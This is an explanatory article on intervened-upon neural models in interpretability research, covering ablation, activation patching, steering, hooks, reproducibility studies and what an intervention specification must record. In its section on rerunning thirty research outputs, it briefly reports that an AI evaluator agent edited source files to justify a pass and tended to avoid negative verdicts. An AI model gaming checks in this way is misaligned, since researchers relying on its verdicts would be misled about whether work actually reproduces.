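# Sharing Intervened-Upon Neural Models for Reproducible Interpretability Research

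## What an intervened-upon model is

An intervened-upon model, or intervened model for short, is a trained neural network together with a deliberate change, called an intervention, that researchers make to its internal values or weights to see how this affects its output. Such models come from interpretability research, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Observing a network as it runs shows which internal quantities go along with a behaviour, while changing one of them and running the network again gives evidence about which quantities cause it. For example, a researcher might silence one part of a language model and find that it no longer completes "The capital of Spain is" correctly. That finding is about the changed network. The published network, called the base model, still completes the sentence correctly, so a colleague who downloads only the base model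 must recreate the intervention before she can check the finding.

### The parts of a language model

Most of this research uses transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. This outline follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model, has 36 layers and uses vectors of 1,280 numbers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream.

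Each layer adds to the residual stream twice. The attention heads make the first addition, working across positions. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, takes information from their residual streams, and writes it into the current token's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also known as a feedforward block) makes the second addition, working on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the neuron activations, and multiplies those by a second matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

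The entries of all these matrices are weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes an input, including the residual stream, the outputs of heads and MLPs, and the values of neurons. They differ from input to input and exist only while the model runs.

### Replacing an activation

An activation intervention overwrites an activation while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. The site of the intervention is specified by a layer, a component, a token position and a set of dimensions (entries of the activation vector). If the base model computes the activation h at the site, the intervention replaces it with g(h, s), and the rest of the network computes from the new value. The source value s is either a constant or an activation taken from another input. In one example from *pyvene* (Wu,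 Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a software library for interventions, the site is dimensions 10 to 12 of the layer 0 MLP output in GPT-2 at token position 3, and s is zero.

A four-dimensional vector h is enough to illustrate the common choices of g. Suppose that at some site, the prompt "The capital of Spain is" produces h = (2, −1, 0, 3), "The capital of Italy is" produces (0, 1, 0, 1), and a third prompt produces (1, 3, 3, 2).

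| Intervention | g(h, s) | Source value s | New activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | s | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Mean ablation | s | (1, 1, 1, 2), the mean over the three prompts | (1, 1, 1, 2) |
| Addition of a vector | h + αs | (1, 0, −1, 0), with α = 2 | (4, −1, −2, 3) |
| Interchange (activation patching) | s | (0, 1, 0, 1), from the Italy prompt | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Interchange within a learned subspace | h + RRᵀ(s − h) | (0, 1, 0, 1), from the Italy prompt | (1.5, −1.5, −0.5, 2.5) |

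Zero ablation, mean ablation and interchange share the same g and differ only in where s comes from, but that difference matters a good deal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that an activation of zero has no special meaning, and according to *The Hydra Effect* (2023) it typically falls outside the range the later layers received in training. Mean ablation keeps the network closer to its usual range. It removes the information that varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, so its meaning depends on the dataset. The mean can also be a table of vectors instead of a single one, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which averages over 20,000 samples separately for each token position.

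Adding a vector to h shifts it without replacing it. Wu and colleagues take the word embedding of "happy" or "sad", scale it by 0.3 and add it to the MLP output of every layer while a small model writes a children's story. When researchers add a vector to push the output in some direction, they usually call it steering.

Interchange shows what the model would do with one prompt if part of its internal state came from another. It is also called "activation patching", but that name is used inconsistently. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms, but lists papers in which "patching" also covers ablations or arbitrary transformations of the activation. A variant, resample ablation, draws the other prompt at random from some distribution and averages the effects over many draws, whereas mean ablation inserts the average activation once. Suppose the later layers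 only squared the first entry. The three prompts have first entries 2, 0 and 1, so mean ablation gives 1² = 1, while resampling gives (4 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 1.67. A resampling result therefore describes a collection of intervened models, one for each draw.

The subspace version exists because the information of interest may lie along a direction that mixes many entries. The columns of R are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and multiplying a vector by RRᵀ gives the part of it that lies along them. In the table, R has a single column, r = (½, ½, ½, ½). The component of h along r is ½(2 − 1 + 0 + 3) = 2, and that of s is ½(0 + 1 + 0 + 1) = 1. The intervention therefore lowers the component by 1 by subtracting r from h. This changes all four entries, but only the component along r is different. The differences between entries stay the same, so the first entry still exceeds the second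 by 3.

In distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the model's weights stay frozen while an optimiser adjusts R until swapping the subspace has the effect that swapping the concept should have, such as making the Spain prompt yield "Rome". R is thus a learned component, like a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained network that splits activations into many features), and the formula alone is not enough to reproduce it. A shared R also needs a note on its matrix convention, because *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) puts the directions in the columns and *ReFT* (2024) puts them in the rows.

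*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines the outcome of a subspace interchange as a new model, identical to the old one except for the mechanism at the site. The same description fits every row of the table. Fixing the base model, the site, g and s gives a function from inputs to outputs that runs like any other network.

### Changing the weights

A weight intervention changes the stored matrices instead, by writing new numbers into them or by further training. For example, an MLP might have two neurons whose activations on the Spain prompt are 1 and 2. Its second matrix has one row per neuron, (0, 1, 2, 1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), so the output is 1 × (0, 1, 2, 1) + 2 × (1, −1, −1, 1) = (2, −1, 0, 3), the same h as before. Setting the second row to zeros changes the output to (0, 1, 2, 1), as does an activation intervention that holds the second neuron at zero.

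If the activation intervention applies at every token position, the two changed networks give the same outputs on all inputs. But the edited row is part of the model's weights, so any file that stores the weights includes the change, and it affects every prompt at every position. Unlike zeroing a row, an activation intervention can act on only one token or take its value from a second prompt.

Activation interventions and weight edits can also point to different layers for the same fact. Causal tracing uses activation interventions to find where a language model stores a fact. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites work by Hase and colleagues showing that this location does not predict which layer is best to edit to change the fact. A shared weight edit is therefore a poor substitute for the activation intervention behind a claim about where a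 fact is stored.

### Hooks, and why they disappear

PyTorch, the programming library behind most of this work, builds a network out of nested modules, roughly one for each component. A hook is a function that the user attaches to a module. PyTorch's *Modules* (2026) describes forward hooks, which run just before or just after the module does and may return an updated value for the rest of the network to use. An activation intervention is a hook that computes g(h, s). A hook that returns nothing and changes nothing only reads the activation. The user can attach a hook to someone else's model without editing its code, and remove it through a handle that PyTorch returns when the hook is attached. The hook runs every time its module runs, including for each new token during text generation, so code that targets one position has to keep track of the position. Both pyvene and NNsight, another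 library for such experiments, build on hooks.

Hooks are held in the memory of the running program. The standard way to save a PyTorch model, which Inkawhich (2018) recommends in *Saving and Loading Models*, writes out the learned parameters and the buffers (other numbers that a module has registered for storage), but not the hooks. A researcher who attaches a hook, measures its effect and then saves the model this way gets a file of the base model, with no warning that the hook is missing. Once the program ends, the intervention remains only in the script that created it. PyTorch can also save the entire model as a Python object, but Inkawhich cautions that this format stores a path to the file that defines the model's class, not the class itself, so a loaded copy can break when the code moves.

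### A hook printed in an appendix

Before there were formats for interventions, researchers shared them as code. Wu and colleagues complain that this code was often specific to one project and hard to maintain and share. Sometimes it was a listing in the paper. In *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021) looked for "expert units", neurons whose activation indicates whether a sentence contains a given concept. They collected example sentences for 1,344 concepts and ranked the neurons for each concept. During text generation, they held the top k neurons at their average value on sentences that contain the concept. In the notation above, g(h, s) = s, where s is that average.

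Fixing just 60 of the 414,720 units analysed in GPT-2 large was enough to make the model mention house sparrows in a story that began "Once upon a time". With 200 fixed, the text became repetitions of "bird". In the smaller GPT-2, fixing 40 units for the concept "man" made "he" as likely as "she" after "The nurse said that".

An appendix prints the Python class that carries out the intervention. Its core is a hook with two working lines:

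```
for i in range(len(output)):
    output[i][units] = values
```

Here `units` holds the indices of the chosen neurons and `values` holds s. The remaining methods find a layer by name, attach the hook and remove it.

The listing makes the operation clear, but nobody can run the bird experiment from it. The constructor's arguments and the forward pass are placeholders, and the code never assigns a value to the variable that should contain the network. The usage example sets five units of a layer called "conv1" to zero. The code doesn't include the indices or values of the 60 bird units, so a reader has to compute them again from the annotated sentences. Suau and colleagues report that this takes only about 37 seconds per concept for GPT-2 on one graphics processor. But they drew a random sample when more than 1,000 sentences were available, so a second computation may pick slightly different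 neurons.

The indexing can also cause a subtler error. The paper describes a layer's output as units by tokens, and the hook indexes the first axis of each example. In a network that stores tokens first, the same line would select token positions instead of neurons.

### Three borderline cases

Researchers often record an activation without changing it, for instance to train a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts some property from the activation. Wu and colleagues count this as a "pass-through" intervention, formally g(h, s) = h, which is convenient in software. But the network computes exactly what it did before, so recording alone does not make an intervened model, and a colleague needs only the base model and the site to repeat it. Probing also provides a different kind of evidence, because a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. In the same paper,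 a linear probe for gender reached 100% accuracy at almost every component of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, while a trained subspace interchange located gender at far fewer places. If someone records activations at layer 10 after an interchange at layer 8, the model is an intervened one because of the interchange.

Changing the prompt from Spain to Italy does not create an intervened-upon model, even though it can alter more activations than any ablation does. The base model is running on another input and still computes every value by its original rule. Causal tracing is a closer case because it starts by adding random noise to the vectors of the prompt's tokens, which resembles damaging the prompt. This counts as an intervention, the addition of a vector at the embedding site, because no text could have produced the noisy vectors. The base model takes each token's vector from a fixed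 table with one row per vocabulary entry, and the noisy vectors match no row.

An ordinary fine-tuned model is the hardest of the three cases to classify. Suppose a company trains a base model further on customer-service conversations and publishes the new weights, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights to load on top of the base. The company changed the weights on purpose, so by mechanism alone this would be a weight intervention. It doesn't count as one because nobody made the change to learn what it does to the output. If such models counted, almost every fine-tuned model on a public hub would qualify and the term would be useless. A model that researchers train to have a planted habit, so that they can study the habit, does count, even though its files may look the same. The classification therefore depends on people's purposes, which the weights do not record, and it can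 change. Someone who later compares the customer-service model with its base to find out what the training changed is treating the training as an intervention. They will need the exact base model and an account of the training that the company may never have published.

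## How far reproducing a result depends on sharing the model

A researcher who reads about an intervened-upon model can rerun the original experiment, test the same claim with a different experiment, or use the model to study a new question. Each use requires something different from the people who made the model, so the case for sharing it depends on which she plans to do.

### Reproduction, replication and extension

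Reproduction means getting the reported result again with the original team's model, code and data. Replication means testing the same claim with an independently built experiment. Extension means using a shared intervened model to ask a question its makers did not ask.

Suau and colleagues fixed 60 neurons in GPT-2 large, which turned a story towards house sparrows. Another researcher would reproduce this result by fixing the same neurons at the same values, giving the model the same opening words and generating text with the same settings. She might replicate it by collecting new sentences about birds, choosing neurons by her own method and testing whether fixing a few dozen of them also produces stories about birds. She could extend it by keeping the model with the 60 fixed neurons and testing whether it has become worse at answering questions about fish.

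The original team has to share the most when others want to reproduce a result. They must supply the intervened model or a full specification of it, the inputs, and the code that turns outputs into the published number. Researchers who want to replicate the result need only a claim precise enough to test. Those who want to extend it need the intervened model in a form that accepts new inputs, but they don't need the original evaluation code.

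Other authors use the first two words differently, and some reverse them. According to *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) swapped its definitions in 2020 to match the rest of science. *Stability is Stable* (2023) reports that the ACM and the US National Academies now use "reproducibility" when a second group works from the same input data, and "replicability" when the group may use different data and methods. That is close to the usage above. But *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) uses "replicability" for a step-by-step copy of the original pipeline, and *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) quotes a similar view from Drummond: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." Readers who see that a team "replicated" a finding should therefore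 check whether the team built anything itself.

### The argument for sharing

The argument for sharing starts from the premise that an interpretability result is a claim about one particular intervened model. A paper's text rarely specifies that model fully, so someone who rebuilds it from the text can end up with a different one. Checking the claim therefore requires either the intervened model itself or a specification complete enough to rebuild it. Each of these steps can be disputed.

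Some claims are about a single model. For example, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, asked Pythia-1B what a person believes when that belief conflicts with the facts. Setting one attention head in layer 4 to zero cut the model's accuracy from 0.86 to 0.34. The 0.34 applies strictly to Pythia-1B with that head set to zero. Replacing the head's output with its average could give a different accuracy.

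A critic can answer that the interesting question is whether language models have heads that track other people's beliefs, not whether someone can reproduce the 0.34. A claim that they do should hold when someone rebuilds the experiment from scratch, and it has little value if it holds only for the original files.

This is right about what the research is for, and a successful replication is better evidence for the general claim than a successful reproduction. But when a replication fails, either the claim is wrong or the new experiment differs from the old one in some way that matters, and it is hard to tell which without the original model. A researcher who has that model can change one thing at a time until the two results agree.

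A prose description of mean ablation can leave out which prompts were averaged. In the earlier example, the mean over all three prompts was (1, 1, 1, 2), but the mean over the Spain and Italy prompts alone is (1, 0, 0, 2). "We mean-ablated the MLP output" describes both ablations, even though they give the later layers different inputs.

This is partly an argument for better methods sections, which is why the conclusion allows a complete specification in place of the model. But some of the content doesn't fit in prose and should be shared as a file. A single learned direction in GPT-2 large, for example, consists of 1,280 numbers.

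Using a different model may not matter, because a strong effect will often tolerate a slightly different average, just as it should tolerate the small numerical differences between computers. But a researcher who has only her own rebuilt model cannot measure how far it differs from the original.

The most serious objection to sharing a model is that everyone who uses it inherits its authors' bugs. Suppose a hook indexes the wrong axis and overwrites token positions instead of neurons. Everyone who downloads the model gets the same wrong intervention and the same number, and their agreement looks like confirmation. Someone who rebuilt the experiment independently would probably get a different number and look for the reason.

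But the bug affected the published number before anyone shared the files, and keeping them private doesn't remove it. With the files, someone whose replication disagrees can look for the cause. This works best if the team also shares a written account of the intended intervention, because the bug is a mismatch between that account and the model. The objection still holds in part. If ten later papers all use one flawed file, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate experiments, and an easy download makes such reuse more likely.

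### Running thirty research outputs again

The most direct evidence on how interpretability research fares when someone reruns it comes from Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that evaluates research by executing its code, and applied it to 30 research outputs in three groups of ten:

- For the first group, an AI research agent received the goal and hypothesis of an established study, such as one on how GPT-2 completes acronyms, and built its own experiments to test the hypothesis.
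- For the second group, an AI research agent received an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm.
- The third group consisted of repositories that human researchers had published with their papers. One was the repository for ROME, a method for locating and editing facts in a language model.

Each output contains a plan, the code, the data, a walkthrough of the code and a report. One evaluating agent runs the code block by block. Another starts a fresh session without access to the report and repeats the experiment from the plan and the walkthrough. A separate agent compares the new results with the originals, allowing a deviation of 5%. Bai and colleagues call this replication, but the agent works from the original implementation, so the process is closer to reproduction. Other agents judge whether the claims match the evidence and whether the findings generalise.

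The agents answer each checklist item with pass or fail. An item counts as passed only if it passed in all three runs of the whole evaluation.

Over 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of coherence, meaning the match between plan, code, results and conclusions. Checks of the code's execution failed 60% of the time on average, but working code can also fail them. The four execution checks cover whether a block runs without error, computes what the description says, duplicates another block, and contributes to the project's goal. Repetitive code fails the third check, on which the agents agreed with human judges only 30 to 40% of the time. The failure rates are also higher because an item counted as failed if it failed in any one of the three runs. When Bai and colleagues took a majority vote of the runs instead, more items passed,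 although execution remained one of the most common sources of failure.

In the acronym project, the research agent looked for the circuit (the subset of components responsible for the behaviour) that lets the model turn "Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". It reported a correlation of 0.66, a measure of how well the circuit accounted for the model's outputs. The evaluating agent found an overlapping circuit but got 0.72 in all three runs. The original code had computed the correlation on only the first 20 examples, and the research agent had left this out of its report. The evaluating agent followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. The new value was better but outside the 5% tolerance, and the human judge had not noticed the problem.

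The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of the checks, only slightly more than the agents' work, which passed 75.0% for the tests of established studies and 75.7% for the open questions. A repository on erasing concepts from language models lacked the code for training probes and for attacking the edited model, although the paper reported results for both. Another, on how models track characters' beliefs, contained a notebook that would not open because its file was missing closing brackets.

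Bai and colleagues also tested two evaluators that could not run anything, one that read only the final report and one that read the whole repository. Their agreement with human experts averaged about 45%, compared with over 80% for the full system, which ran the code. Both reported too many failures.

These figures are a weak guide to the field as a whole, because AI agents produced two thirds of the outputs and the sample included only ten human repositories. The three human annotators were authors of the paper. Each output had only one annotator, so the study did not measure how often two experts would disagree. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass. The team then restricted its access, but it still tended to avoid negative verdicts.

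### Which failures a shared model would prevent

Bai and colleagues don't sort the failures by whether sharing the intervened model would have helped, so we don't know in what proportion of cases it would have, though their examples allow a rough division.

| Failure | Would a shared, loadable intervened model prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Patching an attention head fails because array shapes don't match | Yes, because the site is already set up |
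| The code switches to GPT-2 Medium if the intended model fails to load | Yes, if the file identifies its base model |
| Packages are missing or have changed | Partly, because loading the model still takes compatible software |
| The code for probes and attacks is missing | Partly, because others could run new probes and attacks but not the reported ones |
| The code computes a correlation on 20 examples without saying so | No |
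| The report claims strong support although the circuit scored −4.2% of the baseline | No |
| The report gives no error bars or statistical tests | No |

Sharing the intervened model helps most with errors in constructing it. For example, the human judge criticised the switch to GPT-2 Medium as unjustified, but the code made the switch only after a loading error. Anyone who rebuilt the experiment on a machine where the first model loaded properly would have studied a different network. A saved model with its base recorded would have shown which network the experiment used.

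Sharing the model helps much less with later steps such as evaluation. A downloaded copy of the acronym circuit would still have scored 0.66 on 20 examples and a different score on the full set. But a colleague with that copy would at least have known that the difference came from the evaluation, since both scores came from the same circuit.

Preventing the other failures also requires sharing the evaluation code and data. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *MURANO*, an open-source framework that puts loading, recording, intervention and evaluation in one pipeline. They reproduced two established studies with it, which shows that the approach can work but not how well it works for people who didn't build the tool.

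### Working from the claim alone

Wang and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which the original team supplies almost nothing. They gave three AI systems the central claim of each of 16 recent papers on nine topics, without access to the papers or their repositories. The systems were Mechanist, which uses AI agents to design and run interpretability experiments; Claude Code, a general coding agent; and AI Scientist, an earlier system for automated research. Wang and colleagues call these attempts reproductions, but they are replications because each system had to build its own experiment.

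Three human experts scored how well each system used data, designed the experiment, carried it out and analysed the results. Mechanist scored between 83.3% and 92.2% on these four criteria, roughly 9% to 13% above Claude Code and 31% to 38% above AI Scientist. Two AI judges also ranked Mechanist first, by smaller margins.

The scores measure how well the experiments were conducted, not the share of the 16 claims that turned out to be true, which Wang and colleagues don't report. A replication that contradicted the original paper could still score well if it plausibly explained the difference.

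The errors are more relevant to sharing than the ranking is. One steering experiment required using Recursive Feature Machines to find the vector to add. Claude Code instead used contrastive activation addition, and it kept the strength α fixed, whereas Mechanist tuned it on separate data. Claude Code therefore built a different intervened model from the one the experiment required. If its steering had failed, that would have been weak evidence against the original claim.

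AI Scientist often didn't get that far because it used up its budget dealing with missing packages and unusual dataset layouts and finding model files. Many of its runs ended with only a minimal pipeline. A ready-to-load model would have removed some of these obstacles, but the attempt would no longer have been independent.

### Results that reproduce and are still artefacts

A result can be reproduced perfectly and still be wrong. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar problem in AI research, in which a method returns an explanation even for a network known to contain no relevant mechanism.

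One of its experiments trains probes on BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review is positive. It then does the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights are random. If k of the random copies score at least as well as the real model, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (100 + 1),

so the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The probes beat random guessing at every layer of the real BERT, and by a wide margin. But at no layer was the real model statistically distinguishable from the random copies. Anyone with the same weights, reviews and code could obtain the same accuracies again, and would be no closer to noticing that training had little to do with them.

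When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, the middle layers of the real BERT still did better than the random copies, but by a much smaller margin than over the usual baseline.

These probing experiments involve no intervened model, but the same paper also gives a causal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. One team could set B to zero, find that Y still equals X, and conclude that the mechanism consists of A alone. Another team could set A to zero and conclude that it consists of B alone. If both teams shared their intervened models, both results would reproduce exactly, but the two explanations would contradict each other, and the base model uses both nodes.

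The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help, but a further intervention does. If X is 0 and someone forces A to 1, the base model outputs 1, whereas the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the other explanation in the same way, which leaves the one that includes both. Shared specifications would help here, because a third researcher could see that each team had intervened on only one node and try the missing interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate redundant pathways.

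The comparison with random networks also affects what a team should share. The test applies the whole method to each random network, including any search for a direction or a circuit, so a colleague cannot run it with only the finished intervened model. She needs the code that found the intervention, which would also let her retrain a learned component to see how much the result varies. The test needn't take much compute. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and some alternatives, such as randomly rotating the residual stream at one layer, need at most one pass through the model.

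### Carrying a result to another model

A sound result about one network may not hold for others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what would justify generalizing such a result. He defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, so two networks that differ only in the random seed used to set their initial parameters are different instances.

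This causes problems even for a shared intervention, because the order of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Layer 3, head 1 in one seed has no special connection to layer 3, head 1 in another. Someone who applied a specification written for the first network to the second would silence an unrelated head, and would get no error message because all the shapes match.

Researchers need a way to match the parts of two models before they can say that the models share a mechanism. Trott proposes five criteria: whether the parts do the same job, sit at similar depths, appear at a similar point in training, interact with other parts in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights. He treats doing the same job as the minimum requirement.

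He tried two of these, depth and time of appearance, on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives from token i to the one before it. In a sentence of four tokens, a head with shares of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.8. Trott computed the scores on ten English stories for nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training.

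The heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes, and slightly earlier in the larger models. Their location varied more. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. The finding that these heads appear early in training therefore carried over between model instances much better than the finding that they are in layer 3. The study examined only attention patterns and didn't intervene on the heads, so it doesn't show whether they do the same job in each model. It also covers only closely related models. Trott defends this choice as the easiest case, where generalisation should work if it is possible at all.

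Trott grants that none of this matters to someone who only wants to describe one network, and that the original intervened model is then the right thing to share. Testing an intervention result on other models requires a criterion for recognising the corresponding component, a procedure for finding it, and a set of comparable models to search. MechEvalAgent's test is much less demanding. Its agents get up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or new data, and a single successful example is enough to pass. The human experts thought some of these tests were too shallow, for instance when an agent checked only whether the early layers played a similar role in a new model. Researchers cannot run a stricter test on several seeds for most networks, because few developers release more than one seed. The main exceptions Trott names are Pythia and OLMo 2.

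## What a complete intervention specification contains

An intervention specification is the full record a researcher needs to rebuild an intervened model from its base model. It includes more than the formula g(h, s) and a layer number. Researchers need to know exactly what the original team did to the first model before they can look for the effect in a second one.

| Field | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
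|---|---|---|
| Base model and revision | Exact name, size and version of the weights | "GPT-2" comes in four sizes, and all have a layer 0 and a dimension 10, so the wrong one gives no error |
| Tokenizer and prompt template | How text becomes tokens, and any fixed text around the input | The same sentence produces different tokens or positions |
| Layer and component | The layer, and the exact point inside it | "The MLP" could mean its neurons or its output |
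| Token positions | Indices and where they start, or a rule for finding the token | The intervention hits a neighbouring word |
| Dimensions | Indices and where they start | The intervention overwrites the wrong entries, or the whole vector |
| Operation | The formula g | "Removing" a neuron could mean zeroing it or averaging it |
| Source values | The numbers, or the inputs and procedure that produce them | A mean over other prompts is a different vector |
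| Learned components | The trained vectors or matrices, as files | Training again gives a slightly different direction |
| Strength | The multiplier α, and whether the stored vector already includes it | A colleague applies it twice, or not at all |
| Prompt or generated tokens | Which steps of text generation the intervention affects | The intervention stops too early or carries on too long |
| Numerical precision | The number format | Rounding hides small effects |
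| Software versions | Each library, with its version and loading options | A newer version loads the same weights in another form |
| Evaluation data and metric | The test prompts and the exact calculation | The same intervened model gets a different score |

The evaluation data and metric are not part of the intervened model, but nobody can reproduce the published number without them.

### The value that replaces the activation

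In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire gave the language model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar". After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire removed 18 random neurons from the same layers instead, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91. Yavuz (2026) notes in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that Goodfire did not report which intervention it used to remove the neurons.

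Yavuz compared several interventions on groups of 12 neurons in four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, though he didn't test Goodfire's neurons. Besides zero and mean ablation, he used resampling, which replaces the neurons' values with those from some other prompt, and patching, which takes the values from a prompt chosen for the purpose. All the interventions acted only at the last token of the prompt.

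In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. The experiment measured the margin, which is the score of the correct option minus the score of the wrong one. Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the same selected neurons on ten new questions cut the margin by 24%. Taken alone, these results could suggest that the selected neurons hold information about capitals.

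But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, or with their mean over those questions, the margin changed by 1% at most. The activations are nearly the same whatever the question. They typically had a magnitude of about 2.5 and differed by only 0.12 from their mean on other questions. The model relies on this nearly constant signal, which zeroing the neurons removes, but there is no sign that the neurons carry information about a particular country. If a paper reported only that 12 neurons were ablated, readers couldn't tell whether to expect a drop of 27% or a change of at most 1%.

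The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model must first work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and, for each of the other three models, kept the 10 or 11 that the model could answer reliably. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?").

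| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the model now preferred the first-step answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| The same with 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Median fall in margin, patching from the matching first step | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Median fall in margin, patching from an unrelated two-step question | 85% | 92% | 85% |

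A fall of more than 100% means the model has switched to the first-step answer. Activations from an unrelated question usually didn't cause that switch, but they still removed most of the margin, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the original answer rather than introducing "Simba". Readers couldn't separate the two parts if the specification left out the source prompt.

Zeroing and resampling sometimes give similar results. Yavuz also selected neurons for the two-step questions by the effect of zeroing them. In Qwen3-1.7B, zeroing these neurons lowered the margin by a median of 131%, and replacing their values with those from another question lowered it by 137%. Whether the choice of method matters depends on the neurons, so a team cannot safely omit it from the specification just because it made no difference in an earlier experiment.

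These are small samples, with wide uncertainty around the medians and only one random group per question. They show that two common meanings of "removing" a neuron can give opposite results, but not how often this happens.

The record also needs the list of neurons, not just their number. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For some of the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This was true for 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Two teams could therefore both change the answer from "Scar" to "Simba" by intervening on entirely different neurons.

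The same problem arises even when researchers know exactly how a network works. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* uses tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a program. One of them outputs the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads receives its position in the text through a connection from the input. Zeroing the connection removes the position, so the connection seems to be part of the circuit. Token positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling replaces the position with an identical copy and the connection seems irrelevant.

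An earlier study graded three circuit-finding algorithms against the zero-ablation answer, although the algorithms used or approximated resampling. None fully recovered the circuit. When the graders used the resampling answer instead, and all three algorithms worked on connections, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

Corrupting the prompt involves a similar choice. In one common experiment, researchers run the model on a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then on a corrupted version, and then repeat the corrupted run with one activation restored from the clean run. If the model answers "Paris" again, that activation probably matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways to corrupt the prompt: adding noise to the subject's tokens, as in causal tracing, and swapping the subject for a similar one, such as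 "The Colosseum".

They tried both noise and swapped subjects on 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP activations at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, which would suggest that the model retrieves facts there. With swapped subjects, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swapping gave the sharper result.

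Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network more broadly than token swaps do. GPT-2 small completes their example sentence, "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", with "Mary". Certain heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to Mary. After a token swap, they attend just as strongly to the other name, as they should. After noise is added, they give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens wherever a suitable replacement exists.

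### The site and the metric

GPT-2's circuit for completing that sentence with "Mary" has become a standard test case. Its discoverers checked it by ablating everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" survived:

faithfulness = 100 × (score of "Mary" − score of "John" in the ablated model) / (the same difference in the base model).

The circuit's discoverers reported a faithfulness score of 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* repeats the test with other reasonable settings and gets scores from below 0% to above 100%. The discoverers had ablated whole components, although they defined the circuit as a set of connections between components at particular token positions. Ablating connections at those positions matches the definition best, and it gave a median well above 100%, which means the circuit alone preferred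 "Mary" more strongly than the full model did. Ablating at every position lowered the scores, as did replacing mean ablation with resampling. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

The same paper compares seven earlier studies of this kind and finds that no two used the same settings. Besides the choices above, they differed in whether they ablated the circuit or everything outside it, and in whether they started from a clean prompt and damaged it or from a corrupted one and repaired it. A list of the circuit's components doesn't specify either choice.

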